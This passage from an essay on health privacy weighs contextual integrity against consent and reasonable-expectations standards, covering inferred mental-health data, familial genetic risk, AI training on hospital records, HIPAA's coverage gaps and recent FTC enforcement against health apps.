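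Kumar and colleagues try to make analysts more consistent by attaching guiding questions to each of the nine steps. They demonstrate the method with interviews about Fitbit fitness trackers, 21 from 2013 and 33 from 2017. To find the conditions under which people would share their fitness data with doctors or insurers, they collected every remark that meant "this is fine if" and grouped similar ones into eleven transmission principles, such as need, consent, secrecy and getting something in return. They then checked the interviews against research on doctor-patient communication and concluded that patients normally choose to tell doctors about exercise and sleep when the doctors need to know.

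Automatic transmission from the tracker departs from that norm by sending far more detail and giving patients no chance to explain it. One interviewee's tracker had recorded dozens of flights of stairs during a hurricane because the air pressure kept changing. Kumar and colleagues also considered whether insurers would use the data to charge some customers more. One interviewee expected to benefit from such a scheme but opposed it as a "civil rights issue" because other people would pay the penalty. The researchers recommend that fitness data should not pass automatically to insurers, and that patients should decide with their doctors whether to use it in their care.

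Another team with the same interviews would probably find much the same norms, because the method makes clear where each one came from. But that team might make a different recommendation. Some interviewees liked the idea of discounts for healthy habits, and a team that cared more about prevention could have allowed them with safeguards. Kumar and colleagues present a single analysis, so they cannot show how often two teams would agree. They also do not settle how to handle overlapping contexts, a common problem in the United States, where most people get health insurance through an employer.

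An analyst can also ask experts in the field, who can often report an accepted practice. But they cannot supply a norm where none exists yet, as the biobank study showed, and they can mistake their own habits for everyone's, as with the letters typed overseas.

Diamantis doubts that consulting theorists would help, because the philosophers Nissenbaum draws on disagree about what social contexts are and would add to a judge's uncertainty. Practical experts don't always agree either. In a survey of 78 privacy experts that Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider describe, the Europeans worried more about deepfakes and the Americans more about transparency and mass data collection. The sample was small and the question was about privacy in general, so a panel of oncologists might agree more about cancer records.

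Diamantis also reports that Nissenbaum and her collaborators have rarely engaged with the theory's critics. In September 2025 he searched for papers by Nissenbaum and people who had written with her more than once, at least 55 authors in all. Only six papers cited the critical works he discusses, and only one acknowledged the criticism. He used Google Scholar, which has gaps, and counting citations misses replies that do not name anyone, such as Nissenbaum's answer to critical theorists. Outside that group, Kumar and colleagues answer McDonald and Forte directly. Law scholars seem even less concerned by the criticism, since 85 per cent of the articles that did more than mention the theory adopted it without critical discussion.

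One recent proposal for resolving conflicts between norms does come from within the group. Kirsten Martin, who has written several papers with Nissenbaum, developed it with Kat Roemmich and Florian Schaub. Their paper, which Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider summarise, adds a minimum standard of human dignity that would apply in every context. It draws on the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge a society by what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten core capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and affiliation (being able to live with others and have their respect).

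Under the proposal, a flow is unjust if it pushes anyone below the minimum for any of these capabilities, even if it improves another. An employer could not use medical benefits to justify monitoring workers' health if the monitoring also exposed some of them to exclusion at work. Two analysts would have less room to disagree, because neither could offset a shortfall in one capability with a gain in another, but they could still disagree about where the minimum lies.

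Diamantis similarly suggests a list of practices, such as facial recognition in public spaces, that stay forbidden no matter how used to them people get. He also suggests ranking the values, or always describing the context from one party's point of view. He doubts the result would still be contextual integrity, since each change replaces part of the social context with something fixed.

### Do the other standards escape these charges?

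The table compares how consent and reasonable expectations fare against the same objections.

| Objection to contextual integrity | Consent | Reasonable expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Its values are open to dispute | Mostly escapes, because a judge can check whether someone agreed | Shares the problem, and the judges in *Campbell* split three to two |
| Each side can describe the situation differently | Shares it in part, because organisations dispute what counts as direct care | Shares it, because the answer depends on which patient the court imagines |
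| It favours companies with better lawyers | Does worse, because the company writes the terms | Shares it |
| Accepted practices harden into norms | Mostly escapes, because a change in habits does not sign a form | Shares it if "expect" means "predict" |
| It overlooks vulnerable people | Shares it, because people who depend on a service can hardly refuse | Does better, because the court adopts the affected person's position |
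| It cannot judge new technologies in advance | Does worse, because people agree before anyone knows the uses | Shares it, because nobody has expectations yet |

Consent is the most predictable standard. If the patient clicked "I agree" on terms that mentioned advertising partners, two judges who looked only for consent would both rule for the app company, without asking whether she had read the terms or whether the advertisements harmed her. Agreement between judges is less valuable if they reach it by ignoring most of what matters, although such a simple rule would help a patient whose hospital never asked her.

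The reasonable-expectations standard is about as unpredictable as contextual integrity, as the disagreement between the Information Commissioner and the courts over the Royal Free showed. It has the advantage that English courts have already decided whose point of view counts. Lord Hope's approach in *Campbell* amounts to Diamantis's suggestion to describe the situation from one party's position.

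This approach would largely settle the dispute about the mood app's context. The judge would ask how a reasonable person with depression would understand an app that her doctor had mentioned, and would probably conclude that she saw it as part of her care. The judge could then use contextual integrity to evaluate the flow of her data. Supporters of contextual integrity may object that one party's view is not a social context, but a patient has little reason to mind.

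Choosing the users' point of view does not remove every disagreement, because users differ. Diamantis notes that people use Facebook to meet friends, sell things and campaign. Another person might have downloaded the mood app out of curiosity and see it as a game, and a judge would have to decide whether the same entries deserve less protection in his case. The company could avoid the question by handling every entry as if a patient had written it.

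## What governs health facts that are inferred, or that concern several people?

The patient with the mood app typed her entries herself. Her phone also records where she goes and when she touches the screen, and a company might estimate from those records that she is depressed, although she has told nobody. Such an estimate is inferred data, meaning undisclosed information that someone derived from other data. Both standards are harder to apply to inferred data, or to facts that describe several people at once, such as genetic test results, than to facts a person discloses about herself.

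### The data food chain

Nissenbaum describes inference as a data food chain, in which "higher-order" data are derived from "lower-order" data. Such inference is older than computers. In an example she takes from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, a priest at a party remarks that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted a murder. Another guest then mentions that he was the first person to confess to that priest. Anyone who heard both remarks can infer that the guest confessed to murder, though neither remark is enough on its own.

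The chain starts with what Nissenbaum calls data primitives, the traces that devices record before anyone interprets them, such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click, a pair of GPS coordinates or a reading from a phone's motion sensor. She compares them to a mark in wet sand. A passer-by sees a footprint, a skilled tracker sees that the walker had a limp, and someone who has heard the news may recognise it as an escaped prisoner's. In the same way, a pulse is interpreted as a click, then as a click on a medical website, then as a search for syphilis.

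Inferred facts may be familiar ones, such as heart disease, or categories a company has invented. Data brokers use the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people with little money who live in the countryside. Nissenbaum sees no sharp difference between the two kinds for privacy, because both sort people into groups that someone intends to treat differently.

### From coordinates to depression

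Researchers have tried to use this chain of inferences to find people with depression, partly because family doctors miss about half of cases. *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* (Aalbers, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) studied 217 Dutch adults, 109 of whom had symptoms or a recent diagnosis of depression or anxiety. For up to 43 days, an app recorded each person's location and logged when they opened and closed other apps. The table follows the location data up the chain. The last row is a hypothetical further inference that the researchers did not make.

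| Level | What someone learns | How |
|---|---|---|
| Data primitive | Latitude and longitude | The phone records them at least every ten minutes |
| Place | A "stay point" | The person stays within 150 metres for more than half an hour |
| Meaningful place | Home | Of the three stay points where the person spends most time at night, it is the one visited most often |
| Behaviour | Number of trips | Software counts journeys of at least half an hour between stay points |
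| Health | Probable symptoms of depression or anxiety | A model compares the person with others whose condition is known |
| Further inference | Likely to take sick leave | An employer reasons from the health estimate |

Of the 46 measures the researchers calculated, only the number of trips was consistently useful for predicting symptoms. People who made fewer trips were more likely to have symptoms. The researchers measured a model's accuracy as the chance that it would give a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person with symptoms than to one without, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The model based on trips scored 0.60, compared with 0.51 for a model that used only demographic details such as age and sex.

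Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, had better results with 95 South Korean adults, mostly because their model included each person's depression score at the start. The model combined that score with movement, screen time and app use to predict whether the score would rise, fall or stay the same over two weeks. It was right 70 per cent of the time, but did much worse without the starting score.

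Typing patterns may also help to identify depressive symptoms, according to early research cited in *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma*, a study of trauma survivors. But results from small groups may not hold for the general public. *OAK-Mind* (2026) reports that predicting depression from location data worked substantially worse in a large, varied sample than in a smaller group of students.

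The estimate is not accurate enough for a clinic to treat as a diagnosis. An employer screening thousands of job applicants might still find it useful, and applicants rejected because of a wrong estimate would probably never know why.

### Which norms apply to an inference?

A woman may let a map app track her phone to get directions. Nissenbaum notes that the norms for location data may not suit an estimate of depression derived from that data. Companies commonly assume that the same norms apply. For example, an insurer that buys a fitness-tracking company may treat predictions about customers' hearts the same way it treats their step counts.

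Most people's intuition is that an inferred health fact can deserve more protection than the data behind it. When the American store chain Target worked out from purchases which of its customers were pregnant, people were shocked that a shop could learn this. They might accept tighter rules for records of vitamin purchases, but they probably wouldn't accept that information about a pregnancy deserves no more protection than those records.

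Nissenbaum does not adopt either direction as a general rule. She argues that whether an inference is sound does not affect whether the resulting flow is appropriate. She draws an analogy with fertilizer, which farmers buy for their fields and terrorists have used in bombs. Nobody thinks a right to buy the ingredients includes a right to make the bomb. The danger of the bomb can also justify restricting the ingredients, and in 2011 the US government proposed registering people who bought large amounts of one kind of fertilizer.

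On this reasoning, the woman's agreement to share her location does not settle whether the map company may estimate her mental health. If the company infers a diagnosis that would normally stay confidential between her and the people treating her, an analyst should record a presumptive violation.

The five parameters fit this case awkwardly because nobody sent the diagnosis. The analyst can record that the company acquired it without the patient or her doctor disclosing it, which itself departs from the norm. With the use parameter that Datta proposed, the analyst could object more simply that the company used directions data to assess someone's health.

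Nissenbaum's other difficulty concerns the bottom of the chain. Norms govern things that people understand, such as an address or a drug overdose, but hardly anyone has a view about who may receive a gyroscope reading. She describes a manufacturer of automatic lighting and heating who insisted that privacy was irrelevant to his product because it collected only temperature, light and motion readings. But someone could use them to work out who was in the building and where. A designer may also be unable to predict what others will later learn to infer from such data.

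Secrecy and control seem to avoid this difficulty because a person can withhold a reading without knowing what it means, but Nissenbaum argues that agreeing to share something meaningless is hardly a choice. The reasonable-expectations test works somewhat better, since a court could ask how a reasonable person with depression would feel about the estimate, regardless of what she thought about the gyroscope data. But the test helps only after someone has made the inference and she has found out about it.

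Nissenbaum thinks waiting for clear breaches is untenable. She wants companies to open their inferences to inspection, especially when the raw data and the inferences fall under different norms. She would also require companies to prove that their calculations do no harm, including to people who are misclassified. She offers these as principles and admits that she has no clear recommendations, so a designer of motion sensors would still have to decide what to collect.

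### Can AI infer anything from anything?

Some privacy scholars conclude that if AI can infer any fact about a person from any other, laws that give special protection to health data no longer make sense, because shopping lists and mouse clicks are health data too. Severin Engelmann and Nissenbaum call this position privacy nihilism and argue against it in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*.

Part of their answer is that many striking inferences are weaker than they look. They use the term "conceptual overfitting" for forcing a complicated idea onto data that have little to do with it, usually because the data are easy to get. In one well-known study, researchers used a questionnaire to divide online workers into depressed and healthy groups, trained a model on the colours in their Instagram photos, and concluded that the photos contained markers of depression. But a clinician uses such a questionnaire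 alongside interviews, a medical history and sometimes physical examinations, so learning to predict its results is narrower than learning to recognise depression.

Errors can also build up when a model bases one inference on another, a practice Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping. One project used a phone's motion sensor to infer how a person was moving, then used the movement to infer an emotion. If each step were right 80 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, both steps would be right only 64 per cent of the time. By contrast, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, learned from structures that more than 50,000 biologists had contributed over several decades.

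The Dutch study of phone data was more careful than the photo study, because trained staff interviewed the participants and the researchers had reason to expect that people with depression or anxiety would go out less. The Dutch study's modest result therefore supports the view that not everything can be learned from a phone.

Pointing out bad science gives the nihilists less reason to despair, but it does not protect the person a model describes. Models improve, and some inferences, such as Target's, may already be good enough to reveal a secret. Someone can also lose a job over a poor inference if an employer believes it.

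The rest of their answer is stronger because it does not depend on how accurate AI is. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that inference seriously weakens any law that relies only on the type of data. They propose also regulating the other parameters, as HIPAA does when it specifies who may receive health information and what they may do with it. A legislature could, for example, forbid employers to obtain estimates of their workers' mental health from any source. The rule would cover wrong estimates as well as right ones, and it would not need to list sources such as gyroscopes and photographs. Similar rules could apply to AI assistants that combine separate things a user has told them.

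### Should harm be the measure instead?

Gajavalli and colleagues argue that contextual integrity itself cannot identify the privacy violations of many modern services, because it considers only meaningful data and leaves out what AI infers. They would define privacy as protection against harms from the use of personal data, whether someone disclosed the data or a model inferred them. They borrow from Solove the example of a religious leader who wants everyone to know his faith but does not want anyone to discriminate against him because of it. A rule against harmful use would help him without requiring him to keep his faith secret.

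In one survey, 400 students each considered AI that inferred personal characteristics and used them either to predict who would drop out of a course or to choose job candidates, then rated 14 possible harms. When the AI used demographic details or personality traits, students expected stereotyping, discrimination and manipulation, but were much less inclined to call the data private. Women, older students and non-white students were generally more worried than others. Asking about harms may therefore help to find people whose concerns an average rating hides.

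The results weaken the case for defining privacy as secrecy, but not the case for contextual integrity, which does not depend on calling data private. Gajavalli and colleagues also overstate the problem for Nissenbaum. She admits that her theory is hard to apply to raw signals, but an estimate of depression has a clear meaning, and she argues that norms for health information can apply to it.

The harm standard would be better at catching misuse inside one organisation, as when a hospital searches its own psychiatric records for possible donors. It is weaker when information has not yet been used. If the map company estimates that the woman is depressed and only stores the result, she may be unable to point to any harm, but contextual integrity lets her object that the company should not have the estimate at all. An analyst can still use the students' list of harms when weighing interests,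 so there is little reason to discard either approach.

### Genetic results and relatives

Inference also lets a few people's disclosures expose people who disclosed nothing. Target could recognise pregnant customers because some women had told the company they were pregnant, and it learned what those women tended to buy. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority".

The effect is stronger for genetic data because relatives share DNA. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* (De Groot, 2024) cites an estimate that if 2 per cent of a population let the police search their commercial DNA profiles, the police could trace almost anyone in that population through distant relatives. Checking whether those 2 per cent consented does not protect everyone else.

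De Groot therefore proposes governing flows of genetic information by contextual integrity instead of by consent alone. If the police searched a hospital's genetic database, an analyst using this approach would note that the recipient and the conditions had changed, then ask whether patients might avoid care as a result. In research on a small Indigenous population, one volunteer's DNA can reveal a lot about the whole community, so the analyst would treat the community as a data subject too. The appropriate principle might then be that the community takes part in decisions about the research. In a large general collection such as UK Biobank, individual consent may remain central.

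Two genetic examples show how the approach works within a family. Klinefelter syndrome, in which a man has an extra X chromosome, is not hereditary, so a test result describes only the patient. Harmful variants of the gene BRCA1 are hereditary. By de Groot's figures, a woman who carries one has a 60 to 80 per cent lifetime risk of breast cancer and a 30 to 40 per cent lifetime risk of ovarian cancer, and each of her siblings and children has a 50 per cent chance of carrying it too. The relatives are therefore also data subjects. De Groot concludes that a doctor who tells the patient's sister about a Klinefelter result violates contextual integrity, but one who tells her about a BRCA1 result does not.

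The BRCA1 conclusion depends on the "joint account" model, which the ethicist Michael Parker and the geneticist Anneke Lucassen proposed in 2004. Under this model, a genetic result belongs to the family, and a doctor can share it with relatives as a bank manager shares account details with each holder of a joint account. But the model seems to be a proposal under debate among clinicians rather than a settled norm. In a study of genetics professionals that Victoria Chico cites, only one geneticist and one counsellor said they had ever informed relatives without the patient's consent. An analyst who took that practice as the norm would treat a warning without consent as a presumptive violation that needs justification.

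### Warning a relative against the patient's wishes

Chico (2019), in *Reasonable expectations of privacy in non-disclosure of familial genetic risk*, reaches a similar result through the reasonable-expectations test. Chico starts from an English case about Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. A man with the disease refused to let his clinicians tell his pregnant daughter about it. According to their notes, he feared that his daughters might "get upset, kill themselves, or have an abortion", and he wanted the pregnant one to know only after the birth. The clinicians doubted this was wise but kept his secret. The daughter later sued, saying she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known.

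The High Court struck out her claim in 2015, but the Court of Appeal revived it in 2017, holding that clinicians might owe a duty to a patient's relatives. After a trial in 2020, the High Court accepted that the clinicians had a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality, but ruled that they had not breached that duty.

Chico argues that clinicians stay silent largely because the law appears to let them speak only with consent. Professional guidance already allows warnings in some cases, but it does not explain what makes them lawful. If the duty of confidence protects only reasonable expectations of privacy, a warning breaches that duty only if it violates a reasonable expectation.

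Chico begins with what most people expect in order to work out what is reasonable. In one survey, 93 per cent of the British public said they would give up confidentiality if their genetic information could help relatives facing a fatal but preventable disease. In another study, many patients assumed that clinics already shared such information within families and were surprised to learn otherwise.

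Chico then considers why a particular patient refuses to tell relatives. In about 40,000 genetic consultations, professionals reported 65 such refusals, and only six of those patients gave privacy as the reason. More often, patients wanted to spare relatives anxiety, had lost touch with them or feared blame. In Chico's view, a patient who refuses in order to protect or control someone else has no reasonable expectation of privacy that would count against warning the relative. A patient who wants to keep her own condition from her family may have one, and the clinician must then weigh it against the relative's need to know.

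This would make the hardest decisions very rare, but it has drawbacks. English law lets an adult refuse treatment for any reason or none, but Chico would have clinicians judge a patient's reasons for refusing disclosure. An embarrassed patient may say that she does not want to upset anyone, so the count of six could be too low. Chico also relies on the hospital debts case to argue that an objection does not make an unreasonable expectation reasonable, and that reasoning left the debtors without protection. Under Mourby's proposed presumption, by contrast, the clinic would have to justify every such warning, because the disclosure is not for the patient's own care. The survey is weak evidence about what the father could expect, because it asked about a preventable disease and Huntington's was not preventable.

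### One family under both standards

Suppose a clinic finds a harmful BRCA1 variant in a woman with breast cancer. Her sister is 38 and healthy, and could have extra screening or preventive surgery if she knew. The patient will not tell her because they are estranged.

| Question | Contextual integrity | Reasonable expectations, as Chico applies them |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the result describe? | The patient and her relatives | The patient, though the sister's interests can count against hers |
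| Where does the clinic start? | With the norm of confidentiality, unless it accepts the joint account | With what most patients would expect a clinic to do |
| Does the patient's reason matter? | Only as part of her interests | Yes, and a quarrel is not a privacy reason |
| What favours a warning? | Preventing disease is a purpose of health care | Most people say they would share the information |
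| What counts against it? | Some patients may avoid testing | The patient may have a privacy reason that she has not given |

Both standards probably support warning the sister after the clinic has tried to persuade the patient to tell her and offered to do so on the patient's behalf. Contextual integrity gives better advice about how to warn her, because it considers the type of information sent, which the clinic can change. The clinic could write that the sister may carry a BRCA1 variant and should ask for a test, without mentioning the patient's cancer. The sister may guess who prompted the letter, but she would learn less than from the full result.

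If the patient refuses because she has hidden her cancer from the whole family, she has a much stronger claim on Chico's approach, and the clinic has to balance the two sisters' interests. Under contextual integrity, her reason adds to the harm a warning would do, but preventing her sister's cancer still counts heavily. A letter that does not mention the patient becomes more important under both approaches.

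The case for a warning would be weaker if the condition were Huntington's. The sister could use the information to plan her life or decide about having children, but not to prevent the disease, and she might prefer not to know. Neither the purposes of health care nor the survey of the British public settles whether the clinic should write to her. The clinic would need to find out whether she wanted genetic information before giving her any.

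The clinic could avoid some of these conflicts by telling patients, before testing them, that it may warn relatives who could benefit. A patient who objected could then refuse the test. But if the woman with breast cancer refused for that reason, she might miss treatment suited to her variant, and the clinic would have no result to warn her sister about.

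## Do the norms of medical care extend to training medical AI and to health apps?

When a clinic warns a patient's sister, the information stays within health care. But health data also commonly end up outside it, as when hospitals let companies train AI on patients' records or people enter their symptoms into apps that no doctor runs. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the norms of medical care still apply to the data.

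### Medical privacy law as contextual integrity

The American law professor Barbara Evans argues in *Rules for robots, and why medical AI breaks them* (2023) that medical privacy law already puts contextual integrity into practice. She notes that HIPAA protects information mainly because of where it arose. If a patient tells her doctor that she has just read *War and Peace* and the doctor writes it in her record, that fact becomes health information. Apart from psychotherapy notes, the law has no special category for sensitive facts, and the US health department has resisted pressure to create one for matters such as pregnancy or cancer. Evans sees merit in the department's position because sensitivity depends on circumstances. For example, a blood type is usually not sensitive, but it can reveal that a child's supposed father is not the biological father.

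The law also gives consent a small role. Evans counts 27 ways HIPAA's privacy rule allows patients' information to be shared or reused, and 22 of them need no consent. European countries' medical privacy laws allow many of the same flows, which let health systems track epidemics and arrange organ transplants. The law instead places duties on the people who hold the data. Doctors are fiduciaries, meaning they must act in their patients' interests, and a hospital that breaches confidentiality can lose its licence. Evans thinks this suits medicine because people who are ill and in pain would agree to almost anything that gets them treated.

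Evans concludes from this that the more important a context's ends are, the weaker the case for requiring consent. Using a record without asking is easiest to defend when it saves a patient in immediate danger. It is harder to defend for research, whose benefits are uncertain and often years away, and hardest for advertising. This argument simplifies Nissenbaum's theory, in which the ends of a context are only one layer of the evaluation and an information flow that serves them can still be unfair.

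### The rules that medical AI breaks

The rules in Evans's title are general rules for all AI, not the rules of medical privacy. She mainly criticizes the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which the White House told developers in October 2022 to "seek your permission" before using data. Evans tests this rule on decision-support software, which compares a patient with many earlier ones and suggests a diagnosis or treatment to the doctor.

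If developers train software only on the records of people who consent, the training data will be unrepresentative. Researchers have known for more than 20 years that people who consent to the reuse of their records differ medically from those who refuse, and newer evidence suggests that they differ demographically too. Some people have good reasons to refuse. An immigrant, for example, may fear that the data will reach the authorities. The software may then give worse advice to patients like those who refused. Many tools already work best for white men, who are overrepresented in the training data.

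Bioethicists usually describe people who contribute their data to research as altruistic, because others get the benefit. Evans argues that medical AI is different, because the software works best for the contributors and people like them. Adding more women's records to data that comes mostly from men improves the software for women without making it worse for men. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a general rule that users of algorithms must not harm outsiders. That rule misses the main problem, because the people at risk are the ones whose data trained the software or whose doctors use it.

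This is a strong argument against relying on consent alone, but it has limits. Evans acknowledges that consent causes only part of the bias, since people who cannot get health care leave no records. Contributors also benefit only if their own doctors use the software, so patients whose clinics cannot afford it take a risk without benefiting. And if hospitals removed the right to refuse, some distrustful patients might avoid care, and their later illnesses would be missing from the data.

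Medical AI also poses a problem for the medical privacy rules that Evans defends. Those rules can allow sharing without consent because the people who receive the data usually have professional duties to protect it. Software vendors do not have the same duties. Evans wants lawmakers to fill this gap and says stronger consent rights would do little to help. So even on her account, medicine's permissive norms should extend to AI developers only if they are bound by the same duties to protect the data.

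### Medical data for medical purposes

The philosopher Carissa Véliz also draws on Nissenbaum but reaches a stricter conclusion. In *Not the doctor's business*, Véliz (2020) imagines a patient with stomach pain whose doctor asks about her shopping habits and the model of her car, explaining that the hospital sells the answers to insurers. Most people would object, which suggests that norms already limit what doctors may collect. The example is exaggerated, but The Telegraph reported in 2014 that the NHS had sold insurers 13 years of hospital data on 47 million patients.

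Véliz proposes two principles for codes of medical ethics. Doctors should collect only the data they need for diagnosis and treatment, and medical data should serve medical purposes, with few exceptions. Research is acceptable if patients have consented. Sharing data with the police during a criminal investigation may occasionally be justified, but selling it to third parties is not. One reason to collect less is that hospitals cannot guarantee the security of the data they hold. In 2017, hackers published more than 25,000 private photographs after trying to extort money from patients of a Lithuanian cosmetic surgery clinic.

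The medical-purposes principle clearly rules out using patients' records to set insurance prices or target advertisements. It is less clear whether the principle allows a company to train a diagnostic program on those records and sell it to hospitals, because the purpose is medical but the sale is commercial. If such training counts as research, Véliz would allow it with consent, an arrangement that Evans expects to produce biased software. The word "medical" can also be interpreted broadly, as "direct care" was. For example, a drug company could say that its marketing model helps patients find the right medicine.

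### Reason to expect and reason to accept

Mark Taylor argues in *Legal Bases for Disclosing Confidential Patient Information for Public Health* (2015) that organisations should use confidential records without explicit consent only for purposes that people have reason both to expect and to accept. This test does not depend on classifying the purpose. At the time, Taylor chaired the group that advises on the use of confidential records without consent in England and Wales.

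A notice can give people a reason to expect a use of their data, but not a reason to accept it. For example, patients have no reason to accept a hospital selling their records to marketers, even if the hospital announces the sale. If a hospital secretly helps to train an excellent cancer program, patients may have reason to accept that use even though they had no reason to expect it. *Health Research and Privacy through the Lens of Public Interest* explains acceptance in terms of reasons that the people affected can access and have reason to endorse. Taylor's group likewise asked whether a proposal would be acceptable both to the people whose data it used and to those who would benefit.

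Taylor also cares about who applies the test. Regulations from 2002 offer two main routes for using confidential records in public health. Regulation 3 lets health bodies act at once against infectious diseases and "other risks to public health". Under Regulation 5, the advisory group reviews each application, publishes its reasons, and normally requires applicants to leave out patients who object. Taylor would keep Regulation 3 for urgent threats and use Regulation 5 for slower work, such as reducing obesity. Training a program to predict depression is not urgent either, so by the same reasoning it should go through independent review.

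### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's Health Data Space regulation (2025/327) builds similar checks into a permit system. Hospitals and other data holders must supply data when a national "health data access body" approves a request. The data include medical records, insurance claims, genetic data and readings from wellness apps. Individual researchers and very small firms do not have to supply data unless their country requires it.

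The regulation permits six kinds of secondary use:

- protecting public health
- making policy and regulating health care
- producing official statistics
- teaching in health fields
- research that benefits public health or care, including product development and training algorithms
- improving treatment by drawing on other patients' data

The first three are reserved for public bodies, but companies can apply for the research route. An applicant must show that it needs the data it asks for. If it wants pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names, it must explain why anonymous data would not be enough. The access body publishes its decisions, including its reasons for any refusal.

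Successful applicants work on the data inside a secure computer system and can take out only non-personal results. This answers Mourby's question about whether the Royal Free's records needed to go to DeepMind at all. A trained AI model might be harder to check for personal data than a table of statistics, because models can memorise parts of their training data.

Anyone can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can later reverse the decision. Opting out does not affect permits that an access body has already granted. A country may let public health bodies, or organisations working for them, use the data of people who have opted out if they cannot get the data another way in time. An ordinary company developing a product could not rely on this exception.

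The regulation came into force in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use apply only from 26 March 2029, or from 26 March 2031 for some data, including genetic data and data from clinical trials. A hospital can still agree privately to share records with an AI company, subject to the GDPR and national law, and the new right to opt out covers only secondary use under the regulation.

### Should hospitals share records to train AI?

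Under contextual integrity, releasing records to an AI developer is a presumptive violation, as the Royal Free's transfer was, but it could still be justified. Better diagnosis serves the purposes of health care, so an analyst might approve the release if the developer accepted duties like a hospital's, used the records only to improve diagnosis and made the software available to the kinds of patients who supplied the data. The analyst would not necessarily require patients' consent.

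The reasonable-expectations standard, as Taylor applies it, would also allow training for a purpose patients have reason to accept, but only after telling them about it and, normally, letting them opt out. The two standards therefore differ when patients have never heard of a worthwhile project, and when a patient objects. Under contextual integrity, the benefits can outweigh her objection, while Taylor's approach would normally leave her records out.

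Evans's concern about bias is the best argument for overriding objections, but much of her evidence comes from comparing people who agree to share their data with people who do not. An opt-out probably distorts the data less, because people who do nothing remain in the dataset. It could still distort the data badly if the people who opt out come mainly from groups that the software already serves poorly. Keeping the opt-out and requiring developers to test their software on those groups seems better than using the records of people who have refused.

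### Which organisations does HIPAA cover?

The law gives a patient's doctor detailed duties, but the company behind an app she downloads herself may have few beyond its own promises. HIPAA's privacy rule binds health plans, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and health care providers that send information electronically for billing and similar transactions. It also binds their "business associates", such as contractors that handle records for them.

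| Who holds the information | Does HIPAA's privacy rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A doctor who bills insurers electronically | Yes |
| A health insurer | Yes |
| A company that stores a hospital's records | Yes, as a business associate |
| A fertility app that a woman downloads herself | Generally not |
| The same app, offered through her insurer | Possibly |
| A drug manufacturer | Generally not |
| A shop that infers a pregnancy from purchases | No |

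Millions of people use fertility apps to record their periods, temperature, moods, sex drive and pregnancy tests. *The Great Regulatory Dodge* (Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen, 2023) explains that the companies behind these apps arguably provide health care under HIPAA's definition, which includes services related to a person's health. HIPAA still usually doesn't cover them, because they do not carry out the electronic billing transactions that would trigger coverage. Whether HIPAA protects a woman's pregnancy test result can therefore depend on how the company gets paid.

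### The regulatory dodge

Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen call this a "scoping dodge". Lawmakers regulated certain types of organisation because, at the time, those organisations carried out the activities that mattered. Technology companies then took up similar activities without becoming that type of organisation. In an "exception dodge", a company covered by the law arranges its business to fit one of its exceptions. Their example is payment apps, which come under financial privacy law.

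A scoping dodge can be unintentional, despite the name. A fertility app company, for instance, does not have to do anything special to avoid HIPAA. Users are affected the same way whether or not the gap is intentional. Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that such gaps violate contextual integrity because only some of the activities that raise the same concerns are regulated. They therefore give HIPAA less credit than Evans does.

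Outside HIPAA, the main federal protection is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In privacy cases, the commission has mostly used this power to hold companies to their own promises, which can be weak. The terms of the fertility app Ovia once gave the company a permanent licence to "utilize and exploit" de-identified personal information, including for marketing. A rival, Clue, says it never shares the health data that users track with advertising networks, but a company can change such a policy by giving notice.

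Since 2021 the Commission has also relied on a rule that requires health apps to notify users of data breaches, and it counts unauthorised sharing as a breach. One dissenting commissioner called this a "Rube Goldberg interpretation", after the cartoonist who drew absurdly complicated machines. Even if courts accept the interpretation, the rule mainly requires apps to notify users, which is a much weaker protection than HIPAA's restrictions.

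A single privacy law for every industry would close some gaps, but Nissenbaum and colleagues think recent examples, such as the GDPR and California's privacy law, rely too much on notice and consent. They prefer strong general standards for appropriate information flows, with more specific rules for each sector.

Evans warns against simply extending medical privacy law to companies outside health care. HIPAA's 22 routes for sharing data without consent make sense for doctors, who have professional duties and are trying to treat people, but they would let a retailer share too much. She also notes that a retailer's guess about someone's health is often less accurate than a clinical record, and that a right to consent gives the person a chance to dispute it.

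Evans would separate software intended for clinical care from all other software. Fertility apps fit this division badly because people use them to manage their health without a doctor. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by giving such apps medicine's duty of confidence but not its permission to use data without consent in some cases. That would meet Evans's objection and close the gap that worries Nissenbaum and her colleagues.

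### The case against Hims & Hers

A case against Hims & Hers, an American telehealth company, shows the limits of the current approach. According to Hooper Lundy's *FTC, Utah, and California Sue Hims & Hers Over Billing Practices*, the Federal Trade Commission, Utah and California sued the company on 29 July 2026. They allege that it told Meta and Snap which health conditions its customers had, despite assuring customers that it would not disclose such information. It allegedly did this by uploading customer lists and using tracking pixels, pieces of code that report what visitors do on a website. The complaint also accuses the company of making subscriptions hard to cancel.

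Morgan Lewis' *FTC and State Enforcement Action Highlights Expanding Privacy Risks* (2026) notes that the regulators relied on general consumer-protection laws, not a health privacy statute. The case still consisted only of allegations when the law firms described it. An earlier case suggests what regulators might seek. In 2023 the Commission proposed an order against Easy Healthcare, which makes a fertility app. Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Second Enforcement Action Under Health Breach Notification Rule* reports that the company would pay $100,000 and could never again share health information for advertising.

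Such cases are also rare. IAPP's *The FTC sues Hims over pixel tracking* counts only one other new data privacy case that the Commission brought under its general consumer-protection power in the previous 18 months. That case concerned the dating app OkCupid and ended in a settlement.

### What should health apps be allowed to do?

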